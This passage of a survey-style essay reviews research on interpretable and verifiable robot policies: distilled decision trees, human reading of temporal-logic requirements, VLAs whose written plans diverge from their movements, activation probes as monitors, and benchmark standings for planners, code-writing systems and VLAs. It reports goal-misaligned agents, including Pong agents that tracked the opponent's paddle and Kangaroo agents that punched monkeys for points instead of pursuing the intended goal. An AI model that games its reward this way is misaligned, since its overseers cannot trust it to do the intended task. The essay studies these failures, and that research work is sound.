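In one of Jain and colleagues' problems, a small wheeled robot had to avoid walls. One network could drive the robot into a wall, but the ensembles trained to imitate it turned away at the last step, and the verifier proved them safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the ensembles for behaving differently from the network. If someone proved an ensemble safe and then installed the network, the robot could still hit the wall.

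A tree can also have faults that the original network lacks. In the simplified Pong game, the tree missed balls near the edge of the screen, but the network did not. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults.

High fidelity does not solve this problem, because rare disagreements add up over a long run, as grounding errors do. At 99% fidelity, the chance of 200 matching decisions in a row is 13% if disagreements are independent. Disagreements also range from harmless to disastrous. Bastani and colleagues describe an artificial task in which one policy differs from the teacher in a single decision and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every decision and earns nearly the full reward.

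Closely imitating an unsafe teacher is also a poor way to get a safe policy. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, trained networks made of logical formulas to imitate ordinary networks on 26 planning problems. Within 24 hours, the verifier determined whether the policy was safe for 5 of the teachers and for 16 of the students trained with the better of two methods for verification. It proved only four of those students safe. One of the four had an unsafe teacher, so here too the student's safety proof did not apply to its teacher.

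The simplest solution is to let the tree replace the network, though this may reduce performance. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The tree had 9,757 nodes, so it would be hard for a person to read. The question of fidelity doesn't arise for the trees that König and colleagues retrained with VESPA, because those trees learned by trial and error without a teacher.

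### The Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

A decision tree can suggest what to test even if it does not replace the network. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) built Atari agents that receive named concepts, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball, instead of an image. A small network learned to play from these concepts, and VIPER turned that network into a decision tree.

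The tree for Pong chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been easier to track.

They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both their own agents and ordinary networks that had learned from images did no better than random play. Earlier checks had not revealed this problem. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

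After Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use, the agent learned to play both versions. Its average score in the ordinary game rose from 17.2 to 17.5, so the shortcut had not been useful there.

Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, because the agent learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball. The agent had the correct positions and was rewarded for winning points, as intended, but its rule relied on the false assumption that the opponent's paddle would always be level with the ball. In another game, Kangaroo, the goal itself was wrong. The player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earned more points, so the agents did that instead.

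A proof might not have exposed the Pong shortcut, because a model of the ordinary game would include an opponent that follows the ball, and following that opponent works. To find the shortcut, someone had to read the tree and realise that a sensible player would watch the ball.

Other researchers can now run similar tests on many more games. *HackAtari* (2024) provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games, including versions of Pong in which the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. By the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the collection had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Most changes make a game simpler, so people should do at least as well as before. An agent that does much worse on a simpler version has probably learned a shortcut.

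### What a tree can express

Recent work has eased the limits on fidelity and size more than the dependence on named inputs. A tree can only test the inputs that someone gives it, so the choice of inputs can either hide or reveal a network's false assumption.

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong received information about the ball and its own paddle, but not about the opponent. It was trained to imitate an image-based network, and Delfosse and colleagues later found that networks of this type failed when the opponent was hidden. If VIPER's network also relied on the opponent's position, the tree could have copied nearly all of its moves by using the ball's position instead. Anyone who read the tree to understand the network would then have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the ball.

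The choice of inputs also affects how large a tree has to be. Each test in a tree compares one input with a fixed number. A tree can therefore easily check whether the ball is above the paddle if one of its inputs is the distance between them, but it needs many tests if it has only their two separate heights. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations like this distance from the inputs, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Networks did significantly worse in only one, because a network can calculate the relations itself.

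Putrich and colleagues found a partial solution for planning problems. They took the inputs from conditions already written in the planning domain, such as whether one quantity is exactly one more than another. The learned rules were about five times smaller than with a separate yes-or-no input for every possible value, and the verifier reached verdicts on more of them. The method requires a planning domain that already contains suitable conditions.

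The inputs must also be accurate. Delfosse and colleagues read the positions of objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When they hid 5% of the objects at random and added small errors to the positions, networks that used the named concepts still learned to play about as well in every game except Kangaroo. A household robot may have much worse information, as the ViPlan tests showed. A tree that tests whether the fridge is open can be no more reliable than the robot's judgement of the door.

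## Can people find false assumptions by reading a plan?

Delfosse and colleagues read a decision tree and discovered that their Pong agents were following the wrong paddle. Much of the case for written rules and requirements depends on readers being able to find errors this way regularly. Researchers who use temporal logic, the notation for statements about time, often call it interpretable. A formula has an exact meaning and is usually short, and anyone who knows the symbols can translate it into English. But they may still be unable to work out everything the formula would let a robot do.

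*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than their own authors, so Siu, Leahy and Mann tested it themselves.

### Approving requirements that let the robot lose

They showed 62 people a simple game on a grid. A robot must reach a flag and bring it home without getting caught by opponents, who stand still. Each participant judged 30 written requirements for the robot's route. A simplified example, in which the numbers are time steps, is:

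□[0,20] ¬near_opponent ∧ ◇[0,20] at_flag

From step 0 to step 20, the robot must never be near an opponent, and at some point it must be at the flag. Although this requirement sounds sufficient for winning, a robot that meets it can stop at the flag and lose, because it must also bring the flag home. The correct answer is therefore that the requirement is invalid. Participants could also answer that it was valid, meaning that every permitted route wins, or that no route could satisfy it.

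The requirements appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants received instructions and practice questions for all three formats.

On average, they answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the requirements were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants were usually right about valid requirements but usually wrong about those that permitted a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

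People preferred the English text but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain the result. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, which is a problem for any team that relies on an expert's approval.

The participants were new to the game and had little at stake and no software to help them. A model checker could have settled every case, because the conditions for winning are easy to write down. The experiment is more relevant to goals that nobody has managed to write down completely, where a person has to compare the formula with what they want.

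### Drawing examples before answering

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. In their game, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Fifty-five people took part, split into three groups, and most of them judged whether each of ten requirements was valid.

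One group only had to read the requirements. The other two also had to draw routes on the grid before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three routes that satisfied the requirement and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the requirement.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
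|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 min |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 min |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. These scores are not comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, because that study offered three answers instead of two.

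Drawing routes, like testing a robot, can prove that a requirement is invalid if one route loses, but three winning routes don't prove that it is valid. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a requirement were more likely than those who correctly rejected one to have drawn routes that satisfied the requirement. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but had not found a losing route.

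One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the requirement would stop it. A model checker does much the same when it searches for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest software could find borderline routes and show them to people. For a kitchen robot, such software might show that the written requirement allows the arm to reach across a lit stove for a mug. The owner would then only have to decide whether that was acceptable.

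### Formulas that mean something else

Some readers also misunderstand the formula itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler notation without measured quantities, in *Little Tricky Logic*. They began the project after a robotics researcher made a mistake while explaining the logic in a talk and most of the audience, including some people who knew the logic, didn't notice.

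In one study, students on a logic course and researchers who had used the logic before translated formulas into English and English into formulas. The students got 23% and 24% of the translations into English wrong in two rounds, compared with 15% for the researchers. Writing formulas was harder, with the students getting 47% wrong in both rounds and the researchers 28%.

The questions were about coloured lights and a toy locomotive, but the same mistakes could occur in a kitchen. In the table, ○ means "at the next moment", and *p* U *q* means that *q* eventually happens and *p* holds until then.

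| What the person wants | What the person writes | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never grasps with a full gripper | full → ¬grasp | The robot does not grasp with a full gripper at the first moment |
| The robot opens the fridge exactly once | ◇(open ∧ ○□¬open) | The robot opens the fridge at least once, and there is a last time |
| The robot waits until someone answers, even if nobody ever does | wait U answer | Someone eventually answers, and the robot waits until then |

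The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out □, as in the first row. Four of the researchers' answers contained the mistake in the second row. Half of the students in one round and 9 of the 11 in another misread U as allowing the wait to last forever.

These mistakes matter because a model checker checks only the formula it is given. If the robot starts with an empty gripper, the formula in the first row is true whatever the robot does afterwards, so the checker would pass the faulty rule that closes a full gripper on a mug.

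People can avoid such errors by judging examples instead of writing formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program starts with up to millions of candidate formulas and shows the user one run at a time. The user labels the run as acceptable or not, and the program discards every formula inconsistent with that label. For example, if the user rejects a run in which the robot opens the fridge twice, the program discards the faulty formula in the second row.

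This method still needs to be tested with human users. It also assumes that people can label each run correctly, but the disagreement over the ice-pouring robot shows that they sometimes can't.

### Does this apply to if-then rules?

The decision trees in the first experiment were another way of writing requirements and did not choose the robot's actions. A policy for choosing actions can be easier to read. For example, if a rule closes the gripper whenever a mug is within reach, a reader can predict that action without considering a whole route.

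But to tell whether a set of rules is safe, a reader has to consider everything the rules allow over time, which is closer to the task the participants did badly. For example, the two kitchen rules that form a loop each look sensible on their own.

Zhu found errors by reading GPT-4's rules, so this kind of reading can work. But Zhu knew the system well, and we don't know how many errors were missed. In the nuclear-power experiment that Preece reviewed, researchers had planted the faults, so they could count the ones people missed. People found far more of the faults with an automatic checker than without one. This suggests that readers should use such a checker where they can, even when the rules are easy to read.

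### When a robot's written plan and its movements differ

A person who reads a production rule at least learns about something that controls the robot. When the rule fires, the program carries out its result as written, so a mistake in the rule leads to a mistake in the robot's decision, and correcting the rule changes the decision. A neural network can output an explanation that looks just like a rule, but the network may not act according to it.

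Some VLAs write a short plan before they move. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) describes a simulated robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket. It correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but then picks up the cream cheese.

This kind of VLA learned from demonstrations with written plans. Training rewarded the model for reproducing the plans and for reproducing the movements, but not for movements that achieved what its own plan described. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct and most failures came from the movements, so someone who checked only the plans would have found nothing wrong.

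Wu and colleagues' program, SEAL, then uses the plan to select the movements. For each step, it samples ten sequences of movements from the VLA and simulates the results. GPT-4o compares the final image from each simulation with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

This raised the success rate to between 94% and 97% on familiar tasks. When the background and camera position changed, the robot succeeded in only 45% of trials, still more than 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. Success on new combinations of familiar tasks rose by 15 points as samples increased from one to ten.

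SEAL makes the written plan more like a rule, because the robot rejects movements that don't appear to carry it out. SEAL doesn't check that the plan is right, so if the plan names the wrong can, the robot will get better at fetching that can. The predictions in these tests were unusually good, because they came from the same simulator in which the robot acted. A real robot would need a separate model of its surroundings, and Wu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o can misjudge details of a grasp or miss objects that are partly hidden.

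### Knowing the facts and choosing the wrong action

An observer could instead ask a model about its surroundings. If it correctly answers that the fridge is closed, it seems reasonable to expect it to open the door before reaching in. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this kind of inference in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, using 17 fast models that choose an action from a list without writing reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which reasons first.

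In one study, researchers gave each model text descriptions of situations in simulated households, games, customer service, web browsing and programming. They asked it to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions occurred in situations where the model answered every factual question correctly.

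This figure somewhat overstates the problem. In the simulated environments, 5% to 42% of a model's "wrong" actions were as good as the expected ones. The factual questions may also have left out information the model needed.

The researchers created 1,200 situations in which four facts determined the correct action. Each model received a record of events and a numbered list of four rules. The model had to apply the first rule whose condition was true, or take a default action if none was. A simple program can do this perfectly if it has the four facts.

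The table shows how often four of the models chose the correct action from the record of events, and how often they did so when also given their own answers about the facts. In the last column, a program applied the rules to those answers.

| Model | Record only | Record and its own answers | Program using its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
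| Clef | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

The models had nearly all the information they needed but didn't use it reliably. Working from the record alone, JEV made 251 mistakes. In 125 of them, it skipped the correct rule and applied a later one whose condition was also true. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that was irrelevant to the rules. Rules in a prompt are therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than the same rules in a program.

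Not every model had this difficulty. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time using only the record. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8%, and most of its errors involved a misread fact.

Changing a fact gives a more direct test of whether a model uses it. In the customer-service tasks, the researchers edited one field in a record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

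Li and colleagues tested single decisions from text, not VLAs that control an arm, so their results don't establish how often a household robot would make this mistake. But they show that a correct answer about the fridge door is not enough to predict what the robot will do with the door.

### Readable, correct and used

*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 papers on embodied agents that use language. It argues that researchers need different evidence to show that a piece of text is readable, that it is correct and that the agent uses it.

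ViLaIn translates an instruction and an image into a planning problem in PDDL. A planner may be able to solve this problem even if it lists the wrong objects. Statler keeps a written description of the world and uses it for later decisions. It may update this description because the robot attempted an action, without checking that the action succeeded, so the description can be readable but false.

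A person can check whether the text an agent writes is correct by comparing it with the scene, but they have to edit the text to test whether the agent uses it. ECoT, a VLA that writes out its plan and the positions of objects, lets people make such edits. If someone corrects a position and the robot then moves to the right place, the text has affected the movement, but it may not account for everything the robot does.

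Of the 105 papers in the review, 97 reported a test in which changing a language-based part of the system affected behaviour. Only 76 reported checking that part's content against the robot's surroundings or other physical constraints, and only 30 showed that an observed result led to a revision that changed a later action.

These counts depend on judgement, since one author did most of the classification. The papers are not a representative sample of the field, and they cover many uses of language besides explanations. But the counts suggest that researchers test whether language affects a robot more often than they test whether what the language expresses is true.

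### Looking inside the network

Even a VLA that outputs no text may contain information that people can read. As it processes an image and an instruction, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to predict a fact about the scene from these numbers.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights. In a simulator, OpenVLA picked up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The probes predicted statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the robot has grasped the bowl" from the 4,096 activations at one layer. For each statement, a probe calculates:

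probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights the probe learns, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

The probes were more than 90% accurate for most of the 33 layers. Lu and colleagues then sent the probes' predictions to DIARC, a cognitive architecture, which stored them as beliefs. DIARC could then detect contradictions, such as beliefs that place the same bowl both on the plate and in the drawer.

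The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that always predicts "false" is 95% accurate on a statement that is true in only 5% of the images. The researchers removed only statements that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, so such statements could remain. They also acknowledge that the tasks were very similar. Most objects stayed in the same places, and the robot always moved a black bowl to the plate, so a probe could do well by learning what usually happens.

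Lu and colleagues also collected only successful runs. A monitor is most useful when something goes wrong, for example when the bowl slips from the gripper. These results don't show whether a probe would detect the empty gripper or still predict a successful grasp.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it to choose a movement. For example, the activations might contain the position of every object on the table while the arm's movement depends on the position of only one.

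To test for an effect, researchers can change the activations while the network is running, which is called steering. The probe's weights suggest one way to do it:

h′ = h + αw

α sets the size of the change. With a positive α, the probe's prediction always moves towards "true", because the change adds α|w|² to the probe's score. A new prediction from the probe is therefore not evidence about the robot. The researchers have to run the rest of the network on the changed activations and see whether the arm moves differently.

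They also need to try random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance might spoil a movement. If steering towards "the fridge is open" made the robot reach straight for the shelf, and random changes did not, that would be good evidence that the activations affect how the robot treats the door. It would not prove that the robot always checks the door before reaching in, because other activations could override these in a different kitchen.

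## How much flexibility do explicit rules cost?

The usual objection to written rules is that they are rigid. In Zhu and Simmons's kitchen experiment, one needless condition about empty cabinets made the rule-based robot take 46% more steps to clear the countertops. A robot in a real home would also face many situations that no rule covered.

Flexibility covers several abilities, and a policy can have some without the others. A robot may need to cope with new objects and layouts, finish longer tasks, perform skills that are hard to put into words, recover from surprises, and change its behaviour when its owner wants something new. Evidence from 2026 favours explicit structure for longer tasks and learned policies for skills such as folding clothes. For the other three abilities, the best results mostly come from systems in which a language model writes or chooses the steps, but most of these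 systems leave less that can be verified in advance.

### Longer tasks: a tower of blocks

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang et al., 2026) compares a planner with a VLA on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A simulated arm has to move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. It can place blocks temporarily on a middle platform.

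The planning system learns a PDDL domain from demonstrations, and a standard planner uses that domain to find the moves. An object detector estimates where the blocks are from two camera images, and small trained networks carry out each pick and place. The VLA is π0, which Physical Intelligence released in 2024. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions. One receives only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other receives the correct command for each step, such as "Pick the blue block", and gets the next command once it has completed the previous one.

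| | Planner with learned movements | VLA alone | VLA with correct commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Training time | 34 min | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

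Half of the VLA's 300 demonstrations were complete games with three blocks, while the planner's 50 demonstrations showed only single stacking moves. However, the planner also had the help of labelled links between states, which the VLA did not receive.

It is tempting to conclude that the VLA can't plan. But a puzzle with n blocks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four. If each move succeeds with probability p, and the moves are independent, the chance of finishing is:

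p^(2ⁿ − 1)

For the VLA alone, 0.87⁷ is 38%, close to the 34% Duggan and colleagues measured. For the system with the planner, 0.99⁷ is 93%, close to the measured 95%. Less accurate movements could therefore explain most of the gap on three blocks, and Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the VLA's failures to movement rather than to the order of moves. The formula is only a rough guide, since the VLA failed early in many games and completed most of those in which it got past the fourth of 14 steps.

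With four blocks, the VLA won none of its 50 games, though an 87% success rate per move should have produced wins in about 12% of them. It appeared to repeat the three-block game, in which the best opening is to put the top block on the right platform. With four blocks, the best opening is to put it on the middle one.

The VLA with correct commands cannot fail by choosing a bad plan, so testing it helps separate planning from execution. It still won no games. With four blocks, it carried the top block to the right-hand platform even though the command named the middle one, and it completed this step only when it accidentally dropped the block while passing the middle platform. Adding a planner to a learned policy does not help if the policy does not follow the planner's commands. Duggan and colleagues had not expected this result, since earlier work on π0 had found that such commands improved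 performance on long tasks. They suggest that the variety of blocks and positions within each type of command made the movements less precise.

The puzzle favours the planner because its few rules are complete and never change, the blocks stay in view, and every action is a pick or a place. In ViPlan, too, the planner did far better with blocks than in a household. π0 is also old by the field's standards. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) fits a common scale to 44 policies, and on that scale the best policy of October 2026 has about 35 times π0's odds of succeeding at a given task. The puzzle result is good evidence that explicit structure helps with long, rule-governed tasks such as assembly, but weaker evidence about household tasks such as clearing up after breakfast.

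### Longer tasks in simulated homes

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar division of labour on household tasks. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and records the facts that the goal depends on. It records a statement such as "the apple is in the fridge" only if several views or a successful interaction support it.

A language model then writes a plan, one fragment of text at a time. A program uses a planning domain to block any fragment that cannot lead to an action whose preconditions hold. A tree search compares possible continuations to find one that reaches the goal. The table compares this agent with models that choose each action directly from the current image.

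| Agent | VirtualHome (200 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with planning domain | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with planning domain | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, direct | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct | 91.0% | 50.8% |

A small model with explicit rules beat a model almost seven times its size without them. The rules were not enough by themselves in ALFWorld, where plans can take up to 30 actions. The 27B model scored 32.3% with impossible actions blocked but no search, and 29.2% with only the search.

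Most of the remaining failures were perception errors, for example when a fork blended into the tabletop. These errors were much rarer than in ViPlan's household tasks, perhaps because this agent records only the facts it needs and checks them from several viewing angles.

However, Albinhassan and colleagues supplied the planning domain, and a program derived each goal from the benchmark's symbolic description. The agent therefore started with correct rules and a correct goal, which are two of the three places where a false assumption can occur. Its actions were also whole steps, such as picking up an object, so it never had to control a gripper.

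Structure can improve a VLA without replacing it. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits an instruction into steps such as "pick" and "place" and gives the VLA the current step. The robot moves on from "pick" only if a trained classifier labels the step complete and the gripper is holding something. With five demonstrations per task, this raised success on long simulated tasks from 29.3% to 42.0%, and on a real arm from 40% to 60%.

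### The standings in November 2026

Two larger benchmarks cover more than one puzzle or one kind of home. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and RoboCasa365's leaderboard uses 50 tasks in simulated kitchens. On both, systems in which a language model writes code or constraints now score higher than the VLAs and the world-action models. World-action models are learned policies that predict how the scene will change as well as how to move.

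The leading systems use written code in different ways. COAP, from *Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026), is the closest to a set of written rules. Coding agents wrote its library of programs in advance. These programs measure the scene and determine every movement, and no model runs while the robot works. In *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng et al., 2026), GPT-6 Astra writes a short piece of Python, looks at the result, and then writes the next piece. PyRUA-Lean, from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi et al., 2026), works in much the same way. In *LEAP* (Fan, Hu et al., 2026), a model writes constraints, and a solver finds a movement that satisfies them.

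This table shows success rates on RoboDojo. "New scenes" is the benchmark's generalisation category, in which half of the layouts have new objects, rooms and clutter.

| System | What chooses the movements | Tested by | Overall | New scenes | Precision | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite | VLA | Benchmark | 35.0% | 37.9% | 29.1% | 32.3% |
| VPP2 | World-action model | Benchmark | 32.3% | 29.5% | 35.2% | 37.0% |
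| GPT-6 Astra | Prompted model, one target position at a time | Benchmark | 22.5% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| PyRUA-Lean | Code written during the task | Benchmark | 50.4% | 43.2% | 38.3% | 43.8% |
| GO-3 Nano Preview | Model directing a world-action model | Benchmark | 56.4% | 33.7% | 76.0% | 53.5% |
| Q0-Preview | Model with a planner | Benchmark | 68.9% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| COAP | Code written in advance | Developers | 70.2% | 65.7% | 75.1% | 56.4% |
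| LEAP | Constraints and a solver | Developers | 73.8% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 61.3% |
| HexaShell | Code written during the task, with notes | Developers | 85.0% | 77.8% | 86.3% | 82.9% |

The RoboCasa365 standings show a similar order, but with an interesting exception.

| System | Type | Overall | Single skills | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | VLA | 57.4% | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |
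| Awomo-0.5I | World-action model | 64.4% | 86.5% | 58.8% | 45.2% |
| HexaShell without notes | Code | 59.3% | 65.6% | 50.6% | 61.0% |
| HexaShell with notes | Code | 85.6% | 91.1% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| LEAP | Constraints | 90.1% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 84.0% |

Without notes about each task, HexaShell was worse than both learned policies at single skills, such as operating an appliance door, but better at combining skills in new ways. This fits the Hanoi result that explicit steps help most when a task is long and its parts are familiar.

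The small differences among the top systems don't mean much. The RoboDojo team ran its official tests on hidden layouts, whereas Gao and colleagues tested HexaShell on public ones. LEAP's score comes from only 420 episodes, so its margin of error is about four points either way, and its lead over COAP may be due to chance. But the best code-writing systems lead the best VLA by 35 points or more, which is far too much to explain this way.

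A larger problem is that the systems started with different information. The learned policies were trained on RoboDojo demonstrations. COAP's coding agents practised on separate layouts, where they could compare their measurements with the simulator's true values. Their finished programs also contain the objects' published shapes. HexaShell's notes come from earlier runs of the same tasks. LEAP, PyRUA-Lean and Q0-Preview used no RoboDojo demonstrations or episodes, although the language models in such systems have learned much about the world from other data.

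They also need very different amounts of computing while the robot works. A VLA runs its network throughout the task. Across three other benchmarks, PyRUA-Lean called GPT-6 Astra an average of 8.7 times per solved episode, at a cost of $0.74, and sometimes used a VLA as one of its tools. COAP makes no model calls, and each control step takes about 0.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

The order could change soon. Yang and colleagues report that the best RoboDojo score among the policies they rated, counting partial credit, rose from 21% to 42% within four months of the benchmark's release in July 2026. Anthropic then reported 65% for Claude Fable 5.2, a general model without robot training. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot policies, but notes that they are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain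 unsolved.

### New objects and layouts

A learned policy can score highly on a benchmark without any flexibility. LIBERO, for years the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, tests a robot on the same tasks it was trained on, with the objects moved too little to see. A network can therefore pass by memorising where everything is.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, exposed this by changing one thing at a time. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it fetched the dressing anyway.

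Three VLAs that had scored above 90% on LIBERO scored at or near zero on many of the altered tasks. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while the newer π0.5 worked up to about 0.4 units. These changes also help distinguish errors. Moving the bottle tests whether the robot's belief about the bottle's position comes from the camera, and asking for a different object tests whether the instruction determines the goal.

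*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) gives another sign that LIBERO requires little generalisation. Its program trains no policy but finds demonstrations that resemble the current scene and replays their movements. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO tasks. By November 2026, the best VLA on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard had reached 53%, compared with 78.3% for HexaShell without notes.

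Written code can memorise too. In an earlier version of HexaShell, coding agents wrote about 78,000 lines of tools for individual RoboDojo tasks. Gao and colleagues reran the finished tools on the episodes the agents had practised on, and the tools passed only 36%. An audit found that the tools for seven tasks contained object sizes copied from the practice scenes. On new scenes, this version scored 34.5%, below the best VLA. An auditor could find the copied sizes in the code, whereas Zhou and colleagues had to move the bottle to detect memorisation.

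COAP is a better test of what carefully written code can do. It succeeded in 77.3% of the standard layouts in the generalisation category and 54.1% of the randomised ones. That drop is substantial, but 54.1% is still well above the best VLA's average for the whole category. Some failures were typical of rigid rules, such as one where a fixed size threshold made the program ignore a small watch.

So on new objects and layouts, models that write code for the scene in front of them do best in the benchmarks, followed by code written in advance. Learned policies may compare better in real homes, because COAP relies on known camera settings and object shapes, and nobody can supply the shape of everything in a stranger's kitchen. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from many different homes and showed it cleaning kitchens and bedrooms that were not in that data. A VLA that memorises one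 layout may therefore have been trained on too few layouts.

### Skills that are hard to put into words

Most people can fold a shirt but would struggle to write down how hard to grip the cloth or when to let it slide. The case for learning from demonstrations is strongest for skills like this, because demonstrations can record the movements without anyone having to describe them.

COAP's failures show what a written description leaves out. In one, the gripper closed on the hem of a shirt and the cloth slipped out. The program stores positions and sizes as numbers, but it had no good way to represent how the gripper was holding the cloth. Errors in perception and contact caused 62% of COAP's failures. *RoboHarness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller model that writes code. The model got a full score for stacking blocks in all three runs, an average of 0.067 out of 1 for folding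 clothes, and zero for hanging up mugs.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) reports that the best learned policy averaged 63.0% on four RoboDojo tasks, including folding clothes and pouring, while Claude Opus 5.5, calling tools through code, averaged 55.0%. In the standings, GO-3 Nano Preview has the best precision score from the benchmark's own tests, and it uses a language model to direct a learned policy. The successful planner in the Hanoi study also left the movements to neural networks.

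Fixed movements can prevent a capable model from using its full ability. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of trials on a simple test when it chose among predefined movements using text descriptions. When it controlled the arm from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

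But some skills that look impossible to describe need only a few facts. HexaShell at first plugged in a charger in 9 of 30 episodes. It succeeded in 28 of 30 once its notes on earlier runs included the facts that a charger tilted by three degrees or more never went in and that the robot must not let go until the plug is fully seated. The notes did not help with every grip problem. Episodes in which an object slipped from the fingers succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 91% for the others.

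The evidence here favours learned movements, especially for cloth and other soft materials. A planner or program can call a learned policy for only the parts of a task that need it, so this evidence is not a reason to give the policy the whole task.

### Recovering from surprises

A rule can respond only to problems its author anticipated. When something went wrong in a COAP episode, the program detected the problem 76% of the time but tried a new method only 34% of the time. In one failure, its check found that a cube was still turned the wrong way, but the code had no instruction to push it again.

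VLAs can also retry. In the Hanoi study, π0 often tried again after missing a block, but it kept missing. A prompted model can examine the new situation and try a different action. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes a prompted model called RoboDawn. After seeing one demonstration, it succeeded in 31.2% of RoboDojo episodes with a limit of 60 commands and 47.2% with a limit of 240. The researchers attribute the gain to RoboDawn's ability to recover from failures.

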